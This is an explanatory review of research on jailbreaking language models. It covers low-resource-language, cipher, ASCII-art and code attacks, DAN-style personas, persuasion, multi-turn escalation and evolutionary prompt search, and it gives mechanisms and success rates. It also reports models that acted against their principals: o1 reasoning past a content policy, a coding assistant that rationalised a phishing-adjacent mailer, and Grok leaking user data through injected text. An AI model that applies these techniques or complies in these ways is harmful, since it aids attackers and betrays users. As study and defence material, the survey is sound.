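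Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages, a dataset they named MultiJail. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the prompts in English and to 10.2% on average in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. People who ask in their own language can therefore get unsafe answers without attempting a jailbreak. To simulate a deliberate attack, the researchers added a well-known English role-play prompt, which raised GPT-4's rate of unsafe answers to 28.3% in English and to an average of 40.7% in the other nine languages.

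The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures. Both tested Bengali on the same version of GPT-4 and found rates of 13.3% and 12.7%. But Yong and colleagues classed Bengali as mid-resource, and three of the four languages in their low-resource group had rates more than twice as high.

The gap hasn't closed everywhere. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, found that a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests in English may comply with 45–65% of them in those languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) looked for the cause inside models, testing Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most pairs of language and model, harmful prompts produced less than 10% of the refusal signal they produced in English. The paper suggests that models represent the harmful concepts but don't connect them to refusal. Its evidence that the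 models understood the prompts is weaker, because it rests on the similarity between literal translations and culturally adapted versions of the same prompts.

### Pictures, program code and mathematics

In ArtPrompt, the attacker leaves most of the request in plain English and replaces only the word likely to cause a refusal with a picture of that word made of characters. *ArtPrompt* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested the attack on five models from 2023. When the attacker could choose any of the fonts, the success rate averaged 52%, ranging from 20% for Llama 2 to 78% for GPT-3.5. A reply counted as a success only if a grading model gave it the highest harmfulness score.

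Code-based attacks present the request as programming work. CodeAttack scatters the request's words through a program's data and asks the model to complete the program. CodeChameleon encodes the request and supplies the function that decodes it, so the model doesn't need to have learned the encoding beforehand.

A related method rewrites the request as a mathematics problem. In *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026), this worked when a helper model rebuilt the whole request as a coherent problem. Mathematical notation alone did not explain the success.

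### Codes taught inside the prompt

Yuan and colleagues also invented random alphabets that couldn't have appeared in pretraining, but these failed even with more than ten examples in the prompt. A year later, Huang, Li and Tang got random codes to work on newer models (*Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, 2024). Their prompt uses worked translations to teach the model a randomly generated bijection, a reversible mapping that pairs each letter with its own code. It then gives the request in that code.

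They could adjust the difficulty smoothly. Dispersion, d, is the number of letters that don't stand for themselves. With d = 0 the text is plain English, and with d = 26 every letter changes. A person can almost read the last row in the example table, where d = 3. Encoding length is the number of characters that stand for one letter, so replacing each letter with a two-digit number gives a length of 2.

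Bijection learning succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 86.3% of the 320 requests in HarmBench's test set, with up to 20 random mappings tried per request. Eleven earlier encodings, including Base64, Morse and ROT13, succeeded on only 20.9%, even though a request counted as a success if any one of them worked. Across the models tested, repeated sampling more than doubled the success rate of a single attempt. Each prompt used roughly 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, mostly to teach the model the mapping.

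### The capability argument

These results suggest an argument about how the risk changes as models improve. A model too weak to decode a request is safe by incapacity. A stronger model can decode it and becomes exposed. A model whose safety training also covers the decoded meaning is safe again. One can write the chance of success as a product:

P(success) = P(decodes) × P(doesn't refuse | decodes) × P(useful answer | decodes and doesn't refuse).

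With invented numbers:

| Model | Decodes | Doesn't refuse | Useful answer | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 2% |
| Strong, safety-trained on plain text | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 57% |
| Strong, safety-trained on decoded meaning | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 5% |

The weak model and the well-trained one have similar success rates for opposite reasons, so the last column alone doesn't show which of them would become dangerous if it could read better.

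### Are weak models safe because they can't decode?

Models often can't read the encoded request. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that none of the open models it tested could decode ROT13 and that Llama-3.1-8B couldn't decode Base64 either. In *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, the target models could never restate the original request from Base64 and did so only 3–4% of the time from CodeAttack.

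In the broadest test, Hong and colleagues compared each model's reply to a plain harmful request with its reply to the rewritten version. Rewriting could make a harmless reply harmful, which is what the attacker wants, but it could also make a harmful reply harmless.

| Rewriting | API models: became harmful | API models: became harmless | Small open models: became harmful | Small open models: became harmless |
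|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeChameleon | 47.7% | 1.7% | 31.5% | 21.1% |
| CodeAttack | 35.2% | 6.3% | 28.6% | 26.2% |
| Reversed text (FlipAttack) | 27.3% | 3.8% | 37.4% | 20.4% |
| ArtPrompt | 14.0% | 6.7% | 14.4% | 25.6% |
| Translation | 3.7% | 5.0% | 9.3% | 27.3% |

On average, rewriting removed harmful answers to 24.1% of requests on the small models and 4.7% on the models behind an API. Some cases fit the incapacity explanation well. For example, Ministral-8B answered one harmful request in plain English but returned an empty reply when the same request was reversed.

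Incapacity can't fully explain these results, though. The translation row used Spanish and French, which models such as Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B read well, yet translation reduced harmful answers at least as much as any of the codes did. Because the row used only those two languages, its low success rate isn't evidence about rare ones. Hong and colleagues also describe an ArtPrompt case in which the model refused.

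ArtPrompt also shows that a model can be jailbroken by a prompt it reads poorly. GPT-4 was the best at reading character pictures of the five models Jiang and colleagues tested, and it recognised only 25% of single characters and 3% of strings of two to four. The attack still worked because the rest of the sentence helped the models guess the missing word. For example, a model could guess "capital" in "name the ___ of France" without reading the picture, but it couldn't guess the country in "name the capital of ___".

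A model's skill at reading the pictures also did not predict how often the attack succeeded. Claude 2 recognised 11% of single characters and the attack succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 25% and 32% for GPT-4. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 to read the pictures, its accuracy rose from 10% to 72%, but the share of replies with the highest harmfulness score fell from 72% to 64%, a difference of only four replies in fifty. *ArtPerception* (2025) instead tested which pictures a model reads best, then attacked with those, and reported success rates that matched or beat earlier methods.

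### Do stronger models become more exposed?

CipherChat is the clearest example, since GPT-4 could use Morse code and the Caesar cipher and GPT-3.5 couldn't use either. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) similarly reports that newer frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can learn an arbitrary cipher without fine-tuning, and that their refusals weaken considerably or disappear when they use it. Earlier attacks of this kind had trained the target model on the cipher through a fine-tuning service.

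Huang and colleagues make a stronger claim, that more capable models are more severely jailbroken. In a small test with 35 requests, the more capable model in each family had the higher peak success rate. The full HarmBench results are mixed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable than Claude 3 Haiku (86.3% against 82.1%), but GPT-4o was less vulnerable than GPT-4o-mini (59.1% against 64.1%). Greater capability seems to let attackers use harder codes, but it doesn't always raise the success rate.

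The experiment with mathematical encodings comes closest to showing the whole rise and fall. Success was 21–45% on Vicuna-13B (an old model that is probably weak at mathematics), 50–60% on GPT-4o-mini and 13–32% on GPT-5. But Gemini 3 Flash, a recent model, was the most vulnerable at 58–67%, so the fall depends on the developer and doesn't come automatically with newer models. Even on GPT-5, the encodings raised the success rate at least fivefold, from 2.5% for the same requests in plain form.

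### How useful is an answer given in code?

A model can decode a request and not refuse it, yet still produce nothing useful. Yong and colleagues reported that two-thirds of GPT-4's replies in Hmong and Guarani were unclear. Often the model just identified the language or translated the request into English. Sometimes it misread the request, for instance by taking a computer "script" for the script of a play. Even the successful replies tended to be less detailed than replies to an English role-play prompt.

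Writing in a code can be harder than reading it. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025), the researchers asked several models to name the capital of Hawaii while reasoning in ROT13. Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models couldn't produce legible ROT13 even with the alphabet spelled out for them, though Claude 3.5 Haiku could.

Difficult codes also make a model worse at its task. When Huang and colleagues gave models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in their invented codes, scores fell steadily as dispersion and encoding length increased. An attacker therefore needs a code hard enough that the model doesn't recognise the request and refuse, but easy enough that the reply isn't gibberish. For the smaller models, attack success rose with dispersion, peaked and then dropped to zero.

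### Can safety training cover the decoded meaning?

A model can apparently learn to refuse harmful requests written in a particular code. Yuan and colleagues found that Claude 2 gave valid replies to 96% of the ASCII requests and unsafe replies to none, so it could read the code and still behaved safely. Wei and colleagues had jailbroken GPT-4 with Base64 earlier in 2023, but a later version refused 99.6% of the Base64 requests in tests by Yong and colleagues, who suspected that OpenAI had added protection against it.

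In the MultiJail study, Deng and colleagues tested more directly whether a gap in training was responsible, by adding the missing languages to GPT-3.5's safety training. The rate of unsafe responses fell by about 6 percentage points for plain translated prompts and about 21 points for those combined with the role-play prompt. This is good evidence that the gap was part of the problem. The extra training also made the model somewhat less useful.

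Protecting a model against one code doesn't mean it is protected against others. In Hong and colleagues' tests, most fixed ways of rewriting a prompt had success rates near zero on GPT-5.2, and static obfuscation also works very poorly against recent Claude models. But CodeChameleon succeeded 68% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4 and 94% on GPT-4.1.

A low success rate can also come from refusing anything that looks encoded. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tested for this by giving four open models harmful requests and harmless ones on the same themes, and computing

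Δ = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests.

A model that refuses 95% of both harmful and harmless requests has a Δ of zero, because it is reacting to the format rather than the harm. The four models differed clearly in how often they refused harmful requests written in plain English, but once the requests were encoded, they differed mainly in how often they refused harmless ones. A benchmark with only harmful requests would not have shown this.

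Huang and colleagues found the same problem with guard classifiers when they used three models, one at a time, to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet's inputs and outputs. Claude 3 Haiku cut the attack's success rate almost to zero but also blocked 96% of harmless coded requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as its own guard, blocked no harmless requests but lowered the success rate by only 10 percentage points, from 73.8%, so a model can evidently decode a message without noticing that it is harmful.

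They argue that translating to and from a difficult code uses so much of the model's limited computation that it becomes worse at judging safety. They call this computational overload and contrast it with mismatched generalisation. The falling MMLU scores are consistent with overload, but a model could also do worse at both tasks because it never practised them in that code. Developers can add coded examples to safety training if the problem is a training gap, but giving the model more room to reason might help more if it is overload.

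One recent result suggests that reasoning may not fix this. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) tested five of the cheaper models from frontier developers on derogatory speech in Bangla (Bengali). Understanding the abuse did not reliably lead the models to contain it, even when they reasoned explicitly. The study covers one language and one kind of harm, and the developers' flagship models may do better.

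### The August 2026 finding on Grok and Gemini

In *Zero-click Grok data theft* (20 August 2026), the security company Adversa AI reported using strongly encrypted text to attack two live products. According to the report, xAI's Grok leaked a user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts from the conversation when asked to summarise a web page. This was prompt injection, because the user was the victim. Google's Gemini produced content it normally refuses, which is a jailbreak.

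The company could still reproduce the Grok result on 19 August. It had told xAI on 3 June, and xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix. The company's success rate against Gemini had dropped sharply since June, and it couldn't tell whether Google had changed the filters, the model or both. It hadn't reported the problem to Google, whose disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks.

The finding extends the capability argument from models to products. A model can learn to undo ROT13 or Base64 by itself, but not strong encryption, so these results depended on the chatbot's tools. Adversa AI sells protection against such attacks and published demonstrations without success rates, so the method's reliability is hard to judge, even as of June.

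## Why do role-play and persuasion work on a language model?

Most role-play and persuasion attacks exploit competing objectives, setting a model's helpfulness against its training to refuse. They change the apparent purpose, speaker or setting of a request but leave its words readable. Unlike a cipher attack, they don't require the model to decode anything, so being bad at codes doesn't protect it. The text is also fluent, so a perplexity filter, which flags unusual text, doesn't catch it. The attacker needs only black-box access and ordinary prose.

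In the harmless examples below, a model must never reveal the murderer in a certain detective novel. Real attacks often combine several types.

| Type | What the attacker changes | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Who is answering | The model plays a gossipy librarian who has read the book |
| Nested fiction | Where the answer appears | A character in a story tells another character how the novel ends |
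| Persuasion | The reasons for answering | The user argues that spoilers make people enjoy novels more |
| Claim of permission | Who is asking | The user claims to be the novel's author |
| Literary form | What the task seems to be | The user asks for an analysis of the plot's structure |
| Gradual escalation | What came before the request | The user asks about the suspects, then their alibis, then whose alibi fails |

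### Personas and fiction

The best-known persona is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character who supposedly doesn't have to follow OpenAI's rules. ChatGPT users were sharing versions of it by January 2023. A language model continues a text as its apparent author would, and a persona changes the apparent author. Chua and colleagues found that DAN suppressed a model's refusal signal but left its harm signal high, so the model still seems to detect the harm.

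Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites during the first year of ChatGPT. Users had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The researchers grouped the prompts by similar wording into 131 clusters. The earliest large cluster assigned the DAN persona. Others added a second character who contradicts the model's cautious answers, or built a fictional world and put the whole attack inside it.

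The researchers then tested 55 of these prompts with 390 forbidden questions on six models from 2022 and 2023. On GPT-3.5, the prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, and the best one almost always succeeded. The prompts added less than these figures suggest, because the models often answered questions on subjects such as legal opinions and political lobbying without a jailbreak prompt.

OpenAI had begun to respond by November 2023, when it released a version of ChatGPT against which about 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. But when Shen and colleagues changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. The safeguard apparently detected particular wordings better than the tactic behind them. The prompts from that study are now dated, but role-play and template attacks still drew unsafe replies about a third of the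 time in the 2026 MLCommons benchmark.

### Harmful content as literature

A newer attack puts a harmful procedure into the plot of a cyberpunk story and asks the model to analyse the story's structure, a standard exercise in literary studies. *Adversarial Tales* (2026), a monthly report by the security company F5, describes a test of 40 such stories on 26 models from nine developers. Using a single prompt, the attack succeeded 71.3% of the time on average, with rates for individual models between 35% and 94%.

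F5 argues that the model treats the content as material to interpret, rather than mistaking it for something harmless, and that nothing in the prompt looks like a request it has learned to refuse. That explanation fits mismatched generalisation at least as well as competing objectives. Related research had already used verse, and F5 questions whether developers can fix the weakness by recognising one literary form after another. However, the story already contains the procedure, so a reply may partly repeat what the attacker wrote, and F5 doesn't report how much the replies added.

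### Can you persuade a model the way you persuade a person?

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, drew on decades of social science to list 40 persuasion techniques, from logical appeals to flattery and threats. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests with any chosen technique, then tried 33,600 rewritten prompts on GPT-3.5 itself, which had refused all 42 of the original requests. Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority worked best, succeeding more than 60% of the time for some kinds of harm, while threats worked poorly. The best technique depended on the subject, so a developer couldn't solve the problem by blocking one or two techniques.

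The study's best-known result comes from a second experiment, in which Llama-2-7B-Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each gave harmful answers to at least 92% of 50 requests, while the Claude models of the time resisted. The attacker could use all 40 techniques in each of up to ten trials, so one request could get 400 attempts. Zeng and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be easier to persuade, because GPT-4 produced harmful answers in fewer trials than GPT-3.5. After three trials, however, the attack had succeeded on 88% of requests to GPT-4 and 86% to GPT-3.5, a difference of one request.

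Some of the rewritten prompts also asked for less than full instructions. One published example asks only for a high-level account of some chemistry. A model that answers such a prompt hasn't necessarily been jailbroken, so it matters that the researchers counted only replies with the highest harmfulness score.

Zeng and colleagues compared persuasive prompts with bare requests, which makes it hard to separate the effect of persuasion from that of the extra context. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) paired each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length, tone and context. They tested seven principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the paper. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, were asked for help making six regulated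 substances. Over 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

| Principle | What the persuasive prompt added | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model first answers an easier, related request | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | The person asking is family | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | Many others ask the same thing | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | The person asking is a famous expert | 25% | 35% |
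| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | The user praises the model | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has taken trouble for the model | 24% | 31% |

Compliance rose for every principle on every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. But compliance also differed between the control prompts by up to 38 percentage points, more than twice the average effect of persuasion, even though the substances were the same. The control for social proof, for example, already presented the request as a common topic in university courses. The ordinary framing of a request therefore seems to matter at least as much as the principle under test. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking.

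The commitment result may also have another explanation. Only the persuasive version, not the control, put a detailed answer about a similar substance into the conversation. A model might follow that with a similar answer without having anything like a person's wish to be consistent.

The researchers chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with. This made an effect easier to detect, but it leaves open whether persuasion would work on requests that models refuse nearly every time. The team's preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), found that persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from about 33% to 72%. The newer models were more resistant, and their reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was flattering them. They were also tested on more serious requests, which may explain some of the difference.

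Meincke and colleagues think persuasion such as flattery most likely works on models because they learn from human writing, in which people defer to experts, return favours and go easier on relatives. Human raters then reward replies that seem polite and cooperative. On this account, a model can respond to praise without having feelings because it has learned from many examples what usually follows praise.

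### Gradual escalation

In an attack called Crescendo, the user begins with a harmless question and moves towards the real goal in small steps, referring back to the model's own replies. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) compares it to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which agreeing to a small favour makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one.

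The researchers tested the effect on Llama 2 70B with the mild goal of getting it to swear. Question A asked about the history of English profanity, B asked about the history of one swear word, and C asked for a paragraph using "it". They estimated compliance from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" rather than "I", which usually opened a refusal.

| Questions, in order | Chance of compliance with the last one |
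|---|---|
| B | 36.2% |
| A, B | 99.99% |
| B, C | 17.3% |
| A, B, C | 99.9% |
| A, B, then C naming the word instead of "it" | under 1% |

In the last two rows, the user asks for the same paragraph after the same conversation. When the user named the word, the model was almost certain to refuse. When the user wrote "it", the objectionable part of the request came from the model's own earlier reply, and the model complied. In another test, the chance of compliance mostly rose as the researchers left in more sentences of that earlier reply, but it fell when a sentence mentioned that the word was controversial. This resembles Kwon's finding that forced openings work because models continue what they have started. This evidence comes from one example on one old model, and the first word of a reply only roughly predicts the rest.

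Russinovich and colleagues also automated the attack, using GPT-4 to write each question based on the last reply. If the target refused, the program deleted the question from the conversation and tried another. On 50 harmful requests, the attack succeeded an average of 56.2% of the time against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro. The more widely quoted figures, 98% and 100%, are the shares of requests for which at least one of ten runs worked.

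In ActorBreaker, an attack from *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024), a model lists people, books and organisations connected with a harmful topic, then asks a series of innocent-looking questions about one of them. With the detective novel, the user might ask about an actor in the film version, then the actor's biggest scene, then why the character was so nervous in it. The attacking model can write the whole series in advance by guessing the target's replies.

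ActorBreaker succeeded on 77.7% of requests on average across six models from 2023 and 2024, compared with 49.3% for Crescendo. On o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the rates were 60.0% and 14.0%. In one case, o1's reasoning mentioned OpenAI's content policies, then included a plan to answer anyway. *Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (2026), a later survey, removed parts of the attack to see which mattered. Trying more starting points helped up to a limit, but removing the step-by-step chain of questions weakened the attack substantially on every model. In one setting, success ranged from 77% on DeepSeek-V3 to 27% on Gemini 3.1 Flash, the newest of the four targets.

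### Do the extra turns matter?

Direct comparisons give only modest support for the idea that long conversations wear down a model's defences. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) tested the same attacks in both formats and found success rates of 21.0% as a single prompt and 24.1% as a conversation. The results differed greatly between models. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only as a conversation. For GPT-3.5, every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single prompt.

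*M2S* (2025) condensed successful multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts and found that these often worked as well or better. Multi-turn attacks may therefore work because of the context that the turns build up, which an attacker can sometimes supply all at once. Crescendo's pronoun trick depends on the model's own replies, but other attacks may not.

Multi-turn attacks also tend to get more tries than single-prompt attacks. *MT-JailBench* (2026) describes how ActorBreaker rewrites a question when the model refuses it, and starts again with a different actor if the whole conversation fails. Any difference between its success rate and that of a single prompt is therefore partly due to the extra tries.

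The same caution applies to the largest recent test, Conley and Chang's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), which covered 15 closed models for Cisco. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026), attack success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% for conversations. The rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.1% on single prompts to 73.4% in conversations, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% to 24.7%. But the rate for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell from 34.1% to 7.9%, which suggests that extra turns don't always help the attacker. At the least, a model's score on single prompts is a poor guide to how it will do in a conversation.

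Switching on reasoning cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5%. This is a larger drop than one might expect, since a model could in principle reason its way from a persuasive story to the attacker's conclusion. The Wharton results suggest that persuasion can still be quite effective against models that reason.

### What do real attackers write?

These experiments don't show what criminals do, but *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat research group, Talos, has some evidence. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor keep logs of their users' prompts, and Talos recovered logs that attackers had carelessly left behind.

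Talos found that most of the time, attackers said they were allowed to do what they were asking for, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding. Many attackers claimed to own the machines they were targeting. Others described the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws. Some divided a job into innocuous pieces. One fraudster stored a claim of permission in the assistant's long-term memory so that it would apply to every later session.

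One operator was building a system to send bulk email to millions of people. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the messages "phishing-adjacent". The operator then claimed, in a single sentence that the model could not check, that the recipients were former users of his own site. The model reasoned its way to the operator's conclusion and even came up with an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies.

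Models sometimes resisted. One began to object to a tool for knocking websites offline only after it had written a basic version. Another refused to attack a live website without written authorisation, although the same user got help with password attacks in other sessions by saying things like "my own server". When a model blocked one attacker, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work without objection.

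Talos gives no success rates. Attackers whom the models refused at once may have left fewer traces, so the logs can't show how often a plain claim of permission works. But several people got a long way with nothing more than that. Their success is at odds with the amount of research on elaborate jailbreaks, though someone who wanted help with a biological weapon might well need more than a claim of ownership.

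### What if the claim is true?

The hardest thing about these attacks is that an honest person may send the same text. A novelist may want a convincing letter from a swindler, a nurse may need to know what dose of a drug is dangerous, and a security tester's job is to break into a client's network. Talos found it difficult to tell some real testers from people using testing as a cover. One apparently legitimate researcher gave the model a file listing the machines covered by a bug bounty programme. Another user described the work as a hacking competition while getting into live surveillance cameras.

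Suppose a user gives an AI agent a list of security cameras, writes "these are ours" and asks which ones still have the factory password. If she works for the hospital that owns the cameras, she will use the answer to change those passwords, and a refusal would leave the wards exposed. If she is a stalker, the answer would let her watch the patients. The model has to treat both users alike because their prompts are identical.

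A user's claim of ownership doesn't help the model much in judging whether the user is honest. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who send this request, ten are dishonest. All ten say they have permission, and so do half of the 990 honest users. Of the 505 people who make the claim, about 2% are dishonest, compared with 1% of the whole group. The claim is therefore slight evidence against the user, because anyone can make it and people with bad intentions have more reason to.

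Whether the model should help then depends on the stakes. If q is the share of dishonest users, B the benefit of helping an honest one and H the extra harm from helping a dishonest one, helping does more good than harm when

(1 − q) × B > q × H.

With q at 2%, this holds as long as H is less than 49 times B. Explaining in general terms why factory passwords are risky easily meets that condition. It is much less clear whether running the check on somebody's cameras does. Helping with a weapon that could kill thousands fails the condition, even if nearly everyone who asks is a student. A developer can therefore ignore claims of permission at both extremes, but not in between, where much security, medical and creative work falls.

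When developers make a model stricter in that middle range, it wrongly refuses some harmless requests. In Wei and colleagues' tests, an early Claude model refused even a harmless role-play request. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary role-play prompts, so a filter that relies on meaning will tend to flag harmless role-play too. The trade-off remains in 2026. After researchers at Amazon got Claude Fable 5 to point out known software vulnerabilities, Anthropic added a classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of tests. F5 reports that Anthropic acknowledges the classifier also flags some legitimate coding requests.

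When an honest user and a dishonest one send the same prompt, only information from outside the prompt can distinguish them. Some models in the Talos logs asked for a link to the bug bounty programme or a written agreement. This is a sensible start, but an impostor can write a convincing agreement, so it helps only if someone checks it with the company that owns the machines.

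## How does evolutionary search produce jailbreak prompts?

Evolutionary search automates roughly what the most persistent jailbreak writers in Shen and colleagues' study did by hand. A program tries a pool of prompts on the model, keeps the most promising and makes altered copies of them. It repeats this until a prompt works or the search reaches its limit. Most versions need only the model's replies.

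### One generation, step by step

Genetic algorithms, the classic form of evolutionary search, use terms from biology. The pool of prompts is the population, and each pass through the loop is a generation. A fitness score measures how close a prompt came to success. Selection picks the parents, usually favouring prompts with high scores. Crossover joins parts of two parents, and mutation changes part of a prompt at random. Many versions also copy the best prompts unchanged into the next generation, which is called elitism.

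Suppose there are four templates, A to D, each with an opening and a closing, and the attacker can put any request in between. The program tries each template on five requests, and a judge scores every reply from 0 to 1. The average is the template's fitness. With invented scores, one generation goes like this:

1. **Scoring:** A gets 0.10, B 0.40, C 0.20 and D 0.60. This takes 20 queries.
2. **Elitism:** D, the best, goes through unchanged.
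3. **Selection:** The program draws templates in pairs and keeps the better of each. B beats A, and D beats C, so B and D become parents.
4. **Crossover:** E gets B's opening and D's closing. F gets D's opening and B's closing.
5. **Mutation:** The program rewords one sentence of D to make G.
6. **Scoring the new templates:** E gets 0.70, F 0.30 and G 0.55. This takes 15 more queries.

Only E improved on D, but the average fitness of the population rose from 0.33 to 0.54. The generation used 35 queries in total. If the program saves old scores, a hundred generations would take 1,520 queries.

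GCG, the suffix attack, closely resembles evolutionary search because it repeatedly mutates one suffix and keeps the best copy. Hofer and colleagues ran a version that used random tokens instead of the gradient's shortlists, which was in effect a simple evolutionary search.

### Where does the fitness score come from?

A score that only records success or failure is little help at the start, when every prompt fails and scores zero. Designers therefore look for a score that can rise before any prompt succeeds. The score they choose determines what access to the model the attacker needs.

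Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, took their score from GCG. The fitness of a prompt is

S = log p(target | prompt),

where the target is again an agreeable opening. The chance that a prompt becomes a parent is proportional to e^S, which is just the probability of the target. A prompt that gives the target a probability of 0.20 is therefore twice as likely to be chosen as one that gives it 0.10. This requires token probabilities but no gradients, so it is a grey-box attack in principle, although the researchers ran it on open models.

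AutoDAN starts from a handwritten DAN prompt, which a language model rewrites many times to create the first population. Crossover swaps whole sentences between prompts. A second, word-level search scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, then replaces words in other prompts with high-scoring near-synonyms.

The researchers added these parts one at a time on Llama-2-7B-Chat, counting any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success:

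| Version | ASR |
|---|---|
| Handwritten DAN prompt, no search | 2.3% |
| Plain genetic algorithm, started from an ordinary instruction | 27.3% |
| Started from the DAN prompt instead | 41.5% |
| With a language model doing the mutation | 56.2% |
| With the word-level search as well | 60.8% |

GCG scored 45.4% in the same test. AutoDAN's prompts were also fluent, so a perplexity filter that stopped every GCG suffix on this model had no effect on them. But the search did poorly when Llama 2 had a strong safety-focused system prompt.

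A black-box attacker can't see the probability of the target reply, but can measure how similar the model's actual reply is to it. In *Open Sesame! Universal Black Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023) converted both texts into embeddings and used their cosine similarity as the fitness score. They started with a population of 10 to 30 suffixes of random tokens and scored each suffix on 50 requests per generation. Over 100 generations, finding one universal suffix took 50,000 to 150,000 queries.

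The reported success rates of 91–98% on Vicuna-7B and 96–100% on Llama-2-7B-Chat are hard to trust. A reply counted as a success if it began with "Sure, here is a" and contained none of a few refusal phrases. The setup also told the model to begin that way if it knew the answer, which is itself a jailbreak technique. One of the published successes was a reply to a request about poisoning a water supply, but it only described how to spray crushed cucumber with a bacterium used against garden pests.

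*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses a better judge and borrows its method from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it mutated inputs until something breaks. The search starts with 77 human-written templates, each with a slot for the request. ChatGPT mutates a template by writing a new one in the same style, merging it with another, adding text at the start, shortening it or rephrasing it. The new template joins the pool if it gets at least one harmful answer.

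To judge the replies, the researchers labelled 7,700 by hand and trained a small model on most of them. On replies to questions it hadn't seen, the model agreed with the human labels 96.2% of the time, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4. It graded these replies in 37 seconds, while GPT-4 took almost an hour and a half. Speed matters because the search may need tens of thousands of judgements.

GPTFuzzer has to decide whether to keep mutating a template that works or try one it has neglected. One standard rule picks the template with the highest value of

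r̄ + c √(2 ln N / (n + 1)),

where r̄ is the template's average reward so far, n is how often the program has picked it, N is the total number of rounds and c sets the weight on exploration. Suppose c is 0.5 and 100 rounds have passed. A template with an average reward of 0.6 and 50 picks gets 0.81. One with an average of 0.3 and only two picks gets 1.18, so the program tries it next. GPTFuzzer's own rule also arranges templates in a family tree and reduces the reward for long lines of descent, so that one family doesn't take over the search.

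On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best evolved template worked on 60% of 100 requests, compared with 20% for the best handwritten one. 87% of the requests succeeded with at least one of the five best evolved templates, compared with 47% for the five best handwritten ones. The search had used the same requests for scoring, which inflates the result. But templates evolved on three models at once also did well on 100 new requests. Over 90% of these succeeded on Claude 2 with at least one of the five best templates, and over 60% did on GPT-4.

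### Why keep an archive of prompts?

AutoDAN searches for a single successful prompt, which is all an attacker needs, but a developer who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible also needs a variety of prompts. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) therefore applied quality-diversity search, which looks for the best solution of each kind, to jailbreaks.

Their search fills a grid called an archive. In the main experiments it had ten kinds of harm along one side and ten styles of attack, such as role-play and misspelling, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. A round works as follows:

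1. The program picks a prompt at random and a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt for the new cell's kind of harm and then for its style.
3. The program discards the new prompt if it is too similar to the old one.
4. The target model answers, and a judge compares this reply with the reply to the cell's current prompt.
5. The prompt that got the more unsafe reply keeps the cell.

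The grid comes from MAP-Elites, a 2015 algorithm that researchers have used for many other problems. According to *RainbowPlus* (2025), a later extension, the main change is that language models do the mutating and judging.

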